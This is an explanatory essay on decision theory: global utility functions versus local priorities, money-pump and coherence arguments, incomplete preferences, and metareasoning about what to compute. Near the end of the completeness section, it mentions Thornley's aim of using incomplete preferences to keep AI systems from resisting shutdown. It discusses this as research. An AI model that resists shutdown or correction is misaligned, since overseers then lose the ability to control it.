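# Does a Rational Agent Need One Global Utility Function, or Can It Set Priorities Locally?

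## What a global utility function is, and what "local" can mean

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent would rather have. It is central to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires should bear on its choices. On the standard view, expected utility theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest average utility, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a computer program. The rationality in question is instrumental, so the agent's ends may be selfish, generous or odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends.

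A global utility function gives a number to every outcome the agent could face, on a single scale used in all its decisions. Local priorities are rankings or weights that apply only within one decision problem, one context or one part of the agent. For example, someone choosing between two flats uses local weights if she compares rent with daylight but never asks what the daylight is worth in holidays or years of life. Expected utility theory does not by itself settle how much a single function has to cover, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a rational agent needs a global one.

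### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

In the working definition used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. A preference in this sense is a judgment that explains a choice. Many economists use "preference" to mean only what an agent would choose. An agent is indifferent between two options when it takes each to be at least as good as the other.

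If an agent can put a finite set of options in order, ties allowed, then numbers can record the order, and any numbers will do as long as better options get higher ones. Once outcomes are uncertain, the order is no longer enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 0.6. She gives utility 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 5 to a dry walk with the umbrella and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

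$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

So she takes the umbrella. If we keep the order of the three outcomes but change the numbers to 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 4.4, so she should leave it. The gaps between the numbers must therefore reflect something about her, and there has to be some way to find out how large they are.

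Lotteries can show how far apart outcomes lie in someone's preferences. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets a utility of 0.75 if we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, or 4 if we assign them 1 and 5. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1, and it expresses the same preferences.

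### The four axioms and the theorem

This way of measuring takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to do without the assumption, by starting from preferences over lotteries and placing four conditions on them. In the form now usual, which differs slightly from the original, the conditions are these:

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
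2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B and otherwise C is at least as good as one with the same chance of A and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

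Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The preferences fix this function up to a positive linear change, meaning that if $u$ works, the functions that work are exactly those of the form $u' = au + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and neither is the true scale.

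All four axioms have critics. Completeness is easier to accept when the options are investment portfolios than when the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether an agent's preferences are complete also depends on what "prefer" means. If it means choosing, they are complete automatically, because the agent has to pick something, but if it means judging one option better, the agent may have no judgment to report. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires complete preferences. Most decision theorists still keep a weaker condition, from Richard Jeffrey, that it must be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other axioms.

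Some philosophers argue against transitivity by pointing to comparisons in which the salient feature changes from pair to pair, such as when a buyer compares one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks. Continuity seems wrong to people when one of the possible outcomes is death. Yet people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though hardly any of them would say they accept a small risk of dying for ten dollars.

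The best-known counterexample to independence was introduced by the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. A person faces two choices, each settled by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first, she can have 2,400 dollars whichever ticket is drawn, or an option that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets or 2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the 2,500. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should make no difference to her. No utility function on amounts of money fits both answers.

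The theorem's most important feature for the dispute between global and local, which its critics seldom attack, is that it holds for any finite set of outcomes, however small, as long as the agent ranks all the lotteries over that set. Applied to three holidays, for example, it gives a utility function for only those three. A global function follows only if the agent's preferences meet the axioms over everything it could face. Many theorists intend that scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to the theory, a consequence includes every fact about the person's situation that matters to her, so strictly it describes the whole world she ends up in. Writers leave out most of this description when a decision will not change the surroundings.

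An agent could therefore satisfy all four axioms among holidays, and again among careers, and still have no rate of exchange between the two, because each utility function would have its own arbitrary zero and unit. Decision theorists know the same problem from comparing two people. Even if both rank the three holidays alike and accept the same odds, their utilities don't show whether Cardiff means more to one than to the other.

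### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a rational agent needs a utility function may mean any of three things:

- Description: some utility function fits the agent's choices, so that it behaves as if it were maximising that function. Decision theorists call such a description a representation.
- Norm: the agent should choose in such a way that a representation exists.
- Mechanism: the agent must store a utility function, or compute one, and consult it.

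The theorem supports the description only for agents whose preferences meet the axioms. Without this condition, the claim risks becoming empty. The computer scientist Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, noted that for any history of behaviour one can apparently find preferences under which every act in it was rational. Since such a description would fit any behaviour, anyone who uses it to explain or predict has to limit which preferences and outcomes count.

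The theorem does not show that a rational agent must follow the axioms, so the norm needs a separate argument for that. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, opens by moving from the description to the norm: if you follow certain axioms, a utility function describes your behaviour, so you should have one. The post then raises the obvious question of why anyone would want to follow the axioms. The usual answer is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off. Expected utility theory predicts many real choices badly, but this does not settle whether people should follow the axioms, because they may be choosing worse than they should.

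Under the theory, a choice is rational if no available option ranks higher, however the agent arrived at it. Doyle gives the example of a traveller who chooses well without comparing anything, by copying a better-informed companion with similar tastes. He calls such choices implicitly rational, in contrast to explicitly rational choices, which the agent reaches by calculating and comparing. He recommends the implicit kind for AI systems where possible, because he expects it to need less computation.

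According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility, it takes a separate, controversial premise to get from the claim that a utility function represents a person's preferences to the claim that she really has those utilities. The same preferences also fit other descriptions. An ideal maximiser can be redescribed as someone who has incoherent degrees of belief and fails to maximise expected utility, and the preferences alone do not show which description is true. So some theorists treat utility as a real quantity in the mind, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as only a way to represent preferences.

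Doyle also objected to the mechanism on practical grounds, because the axioms imply utilities for infinitely many possibilities and a finite reasoner cannot hold them all. A short formula can cover infinitely many cases, though, so the objection is weak against an agent such as a trader who cares only about final wealth. It is stronger against agents that care about many unlike things, because nobody knows how to write down a formula for their utilities.

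### Four senses of "local"

A person has one free hour and three unsolved problems: a tax form, a friend's trouble and a research puzzle. Her priorities could be local in at least four ways.

Priorities could be local to a decision problem. Someone filling in a tax form, for example, might compare filing tonight with asking for an extension and think only about money and bother. Leonard Savage, who built the best-known version of expected utility theory for agents that must supply their own probabilities, proposed simplifying decisions in this way. He called the simplified problem a small world, because it leaves out most distinctions between possible states of the world. Experiments suggest that people often construct their preferences on the spot for the problem in front of them instead of looking them up. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim goes further than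 Savage and argues that this finding seriously challenges the traditional demand for coherence among all of one's beliefs and desires.

Priorities could be local to a context or a bodily state. She would put the puzzle first when rested but cannot bear to look at it when tired and hungry, even though the three problems have not changed. The philosopher Richmond Thomason called this general phenomenon the context sensitivity of belief and desire.

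Priorities could be local to a subgoal. Once someone has decided to do her tax form, she needs last year's receipts, and for ten minutes she ranks only the drawers to search. Doyle observed that goals, as AI programs typically use them, don't indicate which of two desirable things is better. But a finite list of goals focuses reasoning in a way that utilities for endless conceivable circumstances do not.

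They could also be local to a part of her. One part worries about the friend while another keeps returning to the puzzle. Software can literally have such parts, since designers may divide knowledge among several subagents. According to Doyle, such a system usually has no unique overall state, and forcing all its parts to agree would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, which was to avoid consulting everything at every step.

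Evidence for one of these kinds of locality is not evidence for the others. The weights used in a small world may come from a global function, with the irrelevant detail removed. Priorities that change with hunger are harder to reconcile with one fixed function, unless hunger counts as part of the outcome. And an agent could have parts with conflicting preferences while its final choices follow a completely stable ranking.

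### Choosing what to think about

The person has not yet used her hour. She cannot work properly on all three problems, so opening any one of them is a choice about what to think about. Decision theorists have long treated inquiry as a choice of this kind. Seeking more evidence is an action, and it is worth taking when seeking first and deciding afterwards has higher expected utility than deciding now. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, in which an agent with limited resources faces a second, metalevel decision problem about how to use them, and working on that problem also uses resources.

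Suppose each problem scores 0 if it stays unsolved and 1 if she solves it. Each problem then has its own scale, and gains on different scales can't be compared without knowing how much each problem matters to her. Suppose the hour would raise her chance of finishing the tax form from 0.2 to 0.9, of finding a way to help her friend from 0.3 to 0.6, and of solving the puzzle from 0.01 to 0.06. The gains are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, so the tax form comes first if all three problems matter equally. If helping the friend matters to her three times as much as the tax form, and the puzzle twenty times as much, the gains in tax-form units are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the order is reversed.

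So to compare expected gains, she needs two exchange rates, and she has to assume that the gains add up and that the problems don't affect one another. The two rates cover only one evening, while a global utility function assigns a number to every outcome she could ever face. The rival views differ on whether the rates have to come from such a function.

Defenders of a global utility function argue that an agent needs a single scale for comparing her options. If she trades her friend's welfare against money at one rate today and another tomorrow, for no reason she would endorse, she can end up with less of both. A related argument is that time spent on one problem is unavailable for others, so a good thinker needs a common measure of the value of another minute of thought on each. Some opponents hold that her values need to cover only the problem at hand, because an unused ranking of everything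 else would add nothing to the decision. Others would have her replace the common scale with standards and plans. She might do whatever is due first, or satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. A last group doubts that there is a single chooser who could have a utility function, and thinks her decision results from several partial values, each active only in some situations.

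## The case from consistent trade-offs

Defenders of a global utility function start their main argument from the waste caused by trading at shifting rates. They claim that an agent can rule out this waste only by trading everything it cares about at consistent rates, and that doing so amounts to valuing everything on a single scale.

### A loop of small payments

The simplest case is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The professor prefers C to A because it pays much more. When the difference in pay is smaller, she goes by prestige, so she prefers B to C and A to B. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 20 dollars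 each time. She ends up with her original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

None of her three preferences is unreasonable on its own, but together they form a loop because she weighs pay against prestige differently from one pair to the next. Priorities that are local to a decision problem allow this.

If she knew all the offers in advance, she could protect herself from this version. She would see that giving up C for B leads to A minus the payments, so she would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first offers to confirm A at once for 20 dollars. If she refuses, he will offer her B for nothing. If she refuses B, he will offer C, and if she refuses C as well, she keeps A for nothing. She reasons backwards from the last step. There she would take C over A, so refusing B means getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B, and refusing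 the opening offer therefore means getting B. If she prefers A to B by more than 20 dollars' worth, her foresight leads her to pay the 20 dollars, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The professor might reply that she has lost nothing she cares about, perhaps because she likes the haggling. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that people pay airlines to fly them somewhere and back, and do not feel cheated. Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. Without some such limit, no series of choices could show that someone is irrational. But the limit is a judgment about what is worth caring about, so the argument no longer rests on consistency alone.

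Even with the limit in place, the money pump is an argument only against cyclic preferences. It gives the professor a reason to rank the three contracts, but not to compare them with anything else.

### One price for a life

The exchange-rate argument seems to offer more, because its conclusion is numerical. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses an example from a psychology experiment of 2000. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

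Yudkowsky then gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a longer list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred lives. The transplant costs $1 million and saves one. The cost per life saved is therefore about $33,000 for dialysis, $100 for training and $1 million for the transplant. Suppose the surgical department buys the transplant while another department turns down ten dialysis machines for lack of money. If Robert moves the $1 million to dialysis, the hospital saves thirty lives instead of one for the same money.

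Now assume that Robert cares only about how many people he saves. Let $L_i(x_i)$ be the number of lives department $i$ saves with $x_i$ dollars, and suppose the departments can spend money in small amounts. If Robert has saved as many people as the budget allows, then for every department that gets money

$$L_1'(x_1) = L_2'(x_2) = \dots = \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of lives saved by the last dollar, and $1/\lambda$ is the price of a life, perhaps 500,000 dollars. If the last dollar saved more lives in one department than in another, moving money to the first would save more lives overall. The departments' average costs per life saved may still differ widely.

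Robert does not need to have a price in mind. If he funds every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life saved and none that costs more than 600,000, and no option falls between, then a price of 510,000 describes his choices as well as one of 590,000. He also does not need to value money for its own sake, since a dollar has a value in lives only because he could have spent it on something else.

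Yudkowsky extends the argument to several goods with a trader called Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She gives eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Robert's choices between saving children and saving old people. Either some relative weight fits all his choices, or he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other. Once every pair of goods has a rate, we can express all of them in one unit, utility.

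The argument works only if goods can be divided finely. Yudkowsky notes that Robert cannot afford an option that saves 100,000 lives for 200 million dollars, although it costs only 2,000 dollars a life. Indivisible options also cause a second difficulty. Suppose Robert must choose one of three programmes. The first saves three children, the second saves three pensioners, and the third saves one of each. Choosing the third wastes nothing, since the first saves fewer pensioners and the second saves fewer children. Yet no fixed weighting of children against pensioners makes it the best choice. A coin toss between the first two programmes would save one and a half of each on average, which is more than the third saves, so the argument for a fixed weighting applies again if Robert is willing to gamble and cares about averages.

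The rates also apply only to a particular budget. A hospital with twice the money would work down to less effective treatments and pay more for each additional life saved. If money cannot move between the two hospitals, this difference in rates wastes nothing. Robert also does not need to know beforehand how he weighs a child against a pensioner. He could pick any allocation that wastes no lives, and an observer could infer the weights from his choice.

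### What the theorems prove

Put generally, the argument runs:

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected utility function will make a dominated choice in some possible situation.
2. A rational agent does not make dominated choices that it can foresee and avoid.
3. Any two things the agent cares about could turn up in one series of trades.
4. So the choices of a rational agent fit an expected utility function that covers everything it cares about.

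Philosophers usually offer this argument as an account of what rationality requires. Writers on AI more often offer it as a prediction about very capable systems, and they cite "coherence theorems" to support its opening premise.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems cited do not show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey give conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but none of them is about dominated choices. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, since they show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they place no conditions on what the agent prefers.

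The complete class theorem, which concerns policies, or rules for choosing an act based on what the agent observes, comes closest. A policy is dominated if some other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance. With the utilities given earlier, the walker does best to take her umbrella if the chance of rain is above one half and to leave it if the chance is below. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, so it would dominate a policy that is always worth 4, and no probability of rain would make the worse policy the best.

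The theorem does link avoidable loss to expected utility, but Thornley points out that it takes the utilities as given. The proof represents each policy as a list of utilities, one for each circumstance, and derives the probabilities from a plane that separates the available lists from all the better ones. An agent that cannot rank its outcomes has no such utilities. The theorem gives probabilities to an agent that already has a complete ranking, so it cannot show that the agent ought to have one.

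According to a LessWrong review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, people who attack such arguments usually know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky never mentions. This complaint is fair for the hospital example, where inconsistent prices do lead to lost lives. But Robert already has a ranking in that example, because he wants as many survivors as possible. When he weighs two groups against each other, the argument rules out only allocations where he could save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

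Gustafsson looks for money pumps instead of relying on theorems. He seeks one against violations of each axiom, though for continuity he finds only something close to one. His pumps for transitivity and independence assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Much of his argument therefore depends on completeness, which is a weak basis for it. Robert Aumann, whom *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes, thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

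### Options that a dollar cannot separate

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them. To find out whether she is indifferent, we add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, her ranking has a gap, even though she would always rather have the egg with the dollar than without it.

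Such preferences have a mathematical form of their own. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that a whole set $V$ of utility functions then takes the place of the single one:

$$X \succeq Y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U_v(X) \ge U_v(Y) \text{ for every } v \in V$$

The agent ranks X at least as high as Y only when all the functions agree. Where they disagree, her ranking has a gap. If we require completeness again, the set shrinks to one function. Nau mentions three reasons for leaving it out: we may know only some of a person's preferences, she may be unable to make finer distinctions, or several decision makers may disagree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* similarly obtains a family of utility functions in a quantum setting.

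She prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has no ranking between the album (B) and either of them. A dealer offers her B for A+, and she may accept, since she does not prefer A+ to B. He then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she has swapped A+ for A and lost a dollar. So incomplete preferences can lead to a dominated choice even though they contain no loop.

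But they do not force her into it, since she could keep A+ or stop at B without going against any preference. Gustafsson himself calls this an implausible way to exploit anyone, because the dealer may end up having only exchanged one object for another. Thornley removes the danger with a simple rule that an agent should never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she follows it, she will not accept A after giving up A+.

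The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. To do so, it would have to forbid Y because she turned down X earlier and Y is worse than X, leaving her with Z, which she likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Everything she could still get would then be worse than X, and with foresight she would never have turned X down.

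Gustafsson answers this kind of defence with a money pump that does not leave the loss to chance. Suppose she owns the egg, and a difference of one or two dollars never settles her choice between the egg and the album. The dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one. She can pay one dollar to keep the egg, pay two dollars to keep it, swap it for the album for free, or swap it for the album and pay a dollar. If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg and pays nothing.

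She reasons backwards again. She might accept or refuse the last offer. If she refuses the free album, she therefore risks paying a dollar for it and cannot get anything she likes better than the free album, so a cautious agent accepts it. One step earlier, she is in effect choosing between the free album and the egg at a two-dollar fee, and she might choose either. At the start, then, refusing risks the two-dollar fee and cannot get her anything she prefers to the one-dollar fee. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept her egg for free by refusing every offer.

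Thornley's rule breaks the chain at its last step. Once she has refused the free album, she will not pay for it. She knows this in advance, so refusing carries no risk. Gustafsson has to exclude the rule, which he does with a principle he calls decision-tree separability. It holds that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available, so the free album she turned down earlier should not affect her choice.

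The dispute over completeness depends largely on separability. Attention to sunk costs is usually a mistake because it makes people act against their present preferences, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Thornley's rule doesn't require this. It applies when an agent prefers neither option, and an agent with gaps in her ranking has to decide such cases somehow. Someone who accepts separability for independent reasons therefore has an argument for completeness, but anyone who doubts completeness can reasonably doubt separability too. A drawback of the rule is that the agent must remember what she has turned down.

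Work on related puzzles has not closed the gap. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which the test with the added dollar reveals incompleteness. They conclude that the test need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and that it arguably does so only if the underlying preferences are complete.

Risk makes the question harder. Suppose a fair coin toss determined which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone then puts a dollar in the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, but she prefers either prize with a dollar added. Yet however the coin landed, she is choosing between one treasure plus a dollar and the other treasure, and she has no preference between those. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer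 the left box. They reject the rival principle that she may take any gamble that is certain not to give her a prize she ranks below what the other gamble would give. If they are right, rationality requires more of her than avoiding certain loss, but she can choose the left box without deciding how much the egg is worth relative to the album.

### Whether the gaps close by themselves

An agent may be able to function with incomplete preferences and still have a reason to complete them. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once saw no such reason. In *Why Subagents?* he described an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. Nau's agent is similar in that it ranks two options only when all the utility functions in its set agree. Wentworth saw nothing wrong with such a group and did not think that others could necessarily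 exploit it.

He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a co-author. In its example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and occasionally get an offer to swap it for another, chosen at random.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom and would trade mushroom for it directly if offered the chance. But they cannot get there by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which John agrees to allow the first move and David agrees to allow the second. They now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

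The contract might hurt David if opportunities to switch away from anchovy came up much more often than opportunities to switch to it. To prevent this, they let a random draw decide whether each promise takes effect, and they set the two probabilities so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before. The only expected change is then more pepperoni and less mushroom, which both welcome.

*Why Not Subagents?* generalises the example. Suppose a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Then it can gain by filling gaps in its preferences in this way. If no such trio exists, some utility function already fits its preferences. So incomplete preferences that contain such a trio are unstable, and an agent that can bind or modify itself will tend to complete them. Wentworth and his co-author present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David have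 to agree about which offers are likely, and they ignore the future when they trade but think about it carefully when they sign.

Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule. A single agent with no preference between mushroom and anchovy can accept the anchovy without a contract if it looks ahead and sees that anchovy can lead to pepperoni. If it does not look ahead, it misses the pepperoni but never finds out, so the loss gives it no reason to change. On Thornley's account, the pressure to change has to come from a designer or a training process that selects the agent's preferences in advance.

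Wentworth answered that the main difficulty is uncertainty rather than foresight. A real agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered, and small decision trees with every branch marked are a poor model of the world. Thornley treats this uncertainty as one more gamble. Suppose an agent that takes anchovy has a 50% chance of then being offered pepperoni, which it would accept with probability $p$. Taking anchovy is then a lottery with a $0.5p$ chance of pepperoni and otherwise anchovy. If the agent prefers either the lottery or mushroom, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

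He also doubts that a designer always gains by filling the gaps. Imagine an agent that cannot look ahead and chooses A over B with probability $q$. In one possible situation, choosing A means missing a later chance of A+. In another, choosing B means missing a later chance of B+, an improved B. If the two situations are equally likely, the chance of a miss is

$$0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$$

whatever $q$ may be. A designer who gives the agent a firm preference changes only $q$, so it makes no difference. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, a firm preference for B brings the risk down to 0.4. To bring it lower, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and then the agent could protect itself with its gaps intact.

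Thornley admits that his defence has a weakness, because an agent with a gap in its preferences has no particular reason to keep it. If someone gave the agent a preference for the egg over the album, it would then choose the egg. By its present standards that choice is no worse than the other, so it would not resist the change. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. His rule also makes the agent behave over time as though it were filling gaps, since every refusal limits what it may take later. He replies that its behaviour would look complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

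### How far the pressure reaches

The argument from waste counts against local priorities. An agent that ranks things in a loop, or spends one budget at different prices for the same good, can end up worse off by its own standards. It does better to remove the inconsistency wherever it can foresee the trades. Thornley has become less sure that advanced systems would know their trades in advance. If they do not, his defence of incomplete preferences has to rest on how they handle uncertain offers, and the case for transitive preferences becomes stronger.

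An agent needs much less than a complete ranking to avoid losses from inconsistent trade-offs. If it had several utility functions, it could choose one at the start of a series of linked choices and keep to it until the end. It would avoid such losses in that series, and it could choose another function for the next. Its choices would be consistent wherever an earlier choice affects a later one, but its trade-off rates could differ elsewhere.

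Defenders of a global utility function can answer that hardly any choices are isolated from the rest. People can spend money on most of the things they care about, so a trade-off rate set in one area tends to carry over to others. Gustafsson adds that a limited mind can meet the demand for completeness if it has a method for ranking any two options it has to compare, just as a calculator has a method for working out sums.

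Both replies have force where one resource serves many ends. But the exchange-rate argument only establishes rates for small changes near the agent's present position. Robert's price of 500,000 dollars a life applies to the last treatments he can afford this year. It does not determine what he would pay with half the budget, or how he ranks a world without hospitals against a world without schools. A global utility function also assigns numbers to those outcomes, but he does not need to compare them to spend his whole budget without waste.

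## The case from choosing what to think about

An agent's thinking time is harder to divide in advance than a hospital's budget, because any of the agent's problems could use the next minute. Defenders of a global utility function therefore say that to think well, an agent needs a common measure for comparing uses of its time, even if it never trades anything.

Such a measure matters only because an agent can do a limited amount of thinking. The chess computer Deep Blue had to evaluate 200 million positions a second to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, who evaluated about three. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) use these figures in *Learning to select computations* to argue that people manage with so little computation because they are very selective about when to think and what to think about.

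### Thinking as a kind of action

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces its decision-theoretic form to 1968, when Matheson noted that one could choose computations by how much they can be expected to improve a decision. I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search the same way. Two decades later, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general framework, rational metareasoning, and tried it on a program that played Othello.

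Their basic step is to treat each computation as an action with a value of its own. Tolpin and Shimony (2011), in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, write the value of a computation $S$ as a benefit minus the cost of the time it takes:

$$V(S) = \Lambda(S) - C(S)$$

Suppose the agent would choose option $\alpha$ on its present beliefs and option $\alpha'$ after doing the computation. The two may turn out to be the same. The benefit is the expected difference in utility between them, with both judged by the beliefs the agent will hold afterwards:

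$$\Lambda(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(\alpha') - U(\alpha)\big]$$

Given what the walker believes now, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. She could study the weather charts until she knew whether it would rain. If she learns that it will rain, which has a probability of 0.6, she takes the umbrella, as she would have done anyway. If she learns that it will be dry, she leaves it at home and gets 10 instead of 5. The expected benefit of studying the charts is therefore 0.4 × 5 = 2, so she should study them if doing so lowers her utility by less than 2.

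Leaving aside the resources it uses, a computation never has a negative expected benefit, because the agent can always ignore the result. The expected benefit is zero if no possible result would change the agent's decision, however much the agent might learn. An agent that always thought about whatever would most reduce its uncertainty would therefore often think about the wrong things.

A woman is choosing between two insurance policies. One costs a dollar more than the other, but she has forgotten which. Each has a 1% chance of containing an exclusion that would cost her $10,000. Looking up the prices gives her one bit of information, since either policy is equally likely to be the cheaper one, and saves her 50 cents on average. Reading the small print of one policy gives her less than a tenth of a bit, since she was already nearly sure it had no exclusion, but saves her about $99 on average.

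Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the most informative computation can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. Informativeness and value coincide exactly when the agent's final task is to state probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them. For other tasks, the agent needs utilities to know what is worth thinking about. This part of the case for a utility function is therefore strong, but it doesn't establish how much the function has to cover.

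### When to stop

A single computation is often only a step towards a decision, so the agent has to plan its thinking. Researchers model this as a metalevel decision process. Its states are the beliefs the agent might have, and its actions are the available computations, plus one that ends deliberation. Each computation moves the agent to new beliefs and costs $c$. Stopping pays the expected utility of whichever option then looks best. Hay and colleagues show that any policy for choosing computations has the value

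$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i - cN\big]$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected utility of option $i$ when the agent stops, and $N$ is the number of computations it has done by then.

Looking only one step ahead makes an agent stop thinking too early. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits would do so much harm that one reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify calling off an evacuation, although two might be. If she judged each simulation as though it were the last, she would run neither.

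Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. Perfect information is worth 2 to the walker, so if $c$ is 0.1 for each step of her study, she should take no more than twenty steps on average. On a particular day she might reasonably take more, because the evidence can keep returning to an even balance, and each time it does, she has as much reason to take another step as she had at the start.

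The formula uses expected utilities from only one decision, but it depends on all the options in that decision. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent has three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and the second either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, while the third has a known value. If the known value is very low, examining the first option brings an average benefit of 0.25 and examining the second brings none, since the second would still look best either way. If the known value is 1, examining the first still brings 0.25 but examining the second brings 0.375, so the agent should start with the second. An agent therefore has to consider at least all the options in a decision when it sets priorities for thinking.

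### Programs that choose their computations

Finding the best policy exactly usually takes too much computation, but a program can learn a good approximation. Callaway and colleagues estimated the value of a computation by mixing three quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of doing the computation and then stopping, the benefit of knowing everything, and the benefit of knowing everything relevant to that computation. They then subtracted a multiple of the penalty for computing. Their program tried different weights for each part and kept those that produced the highest reward.

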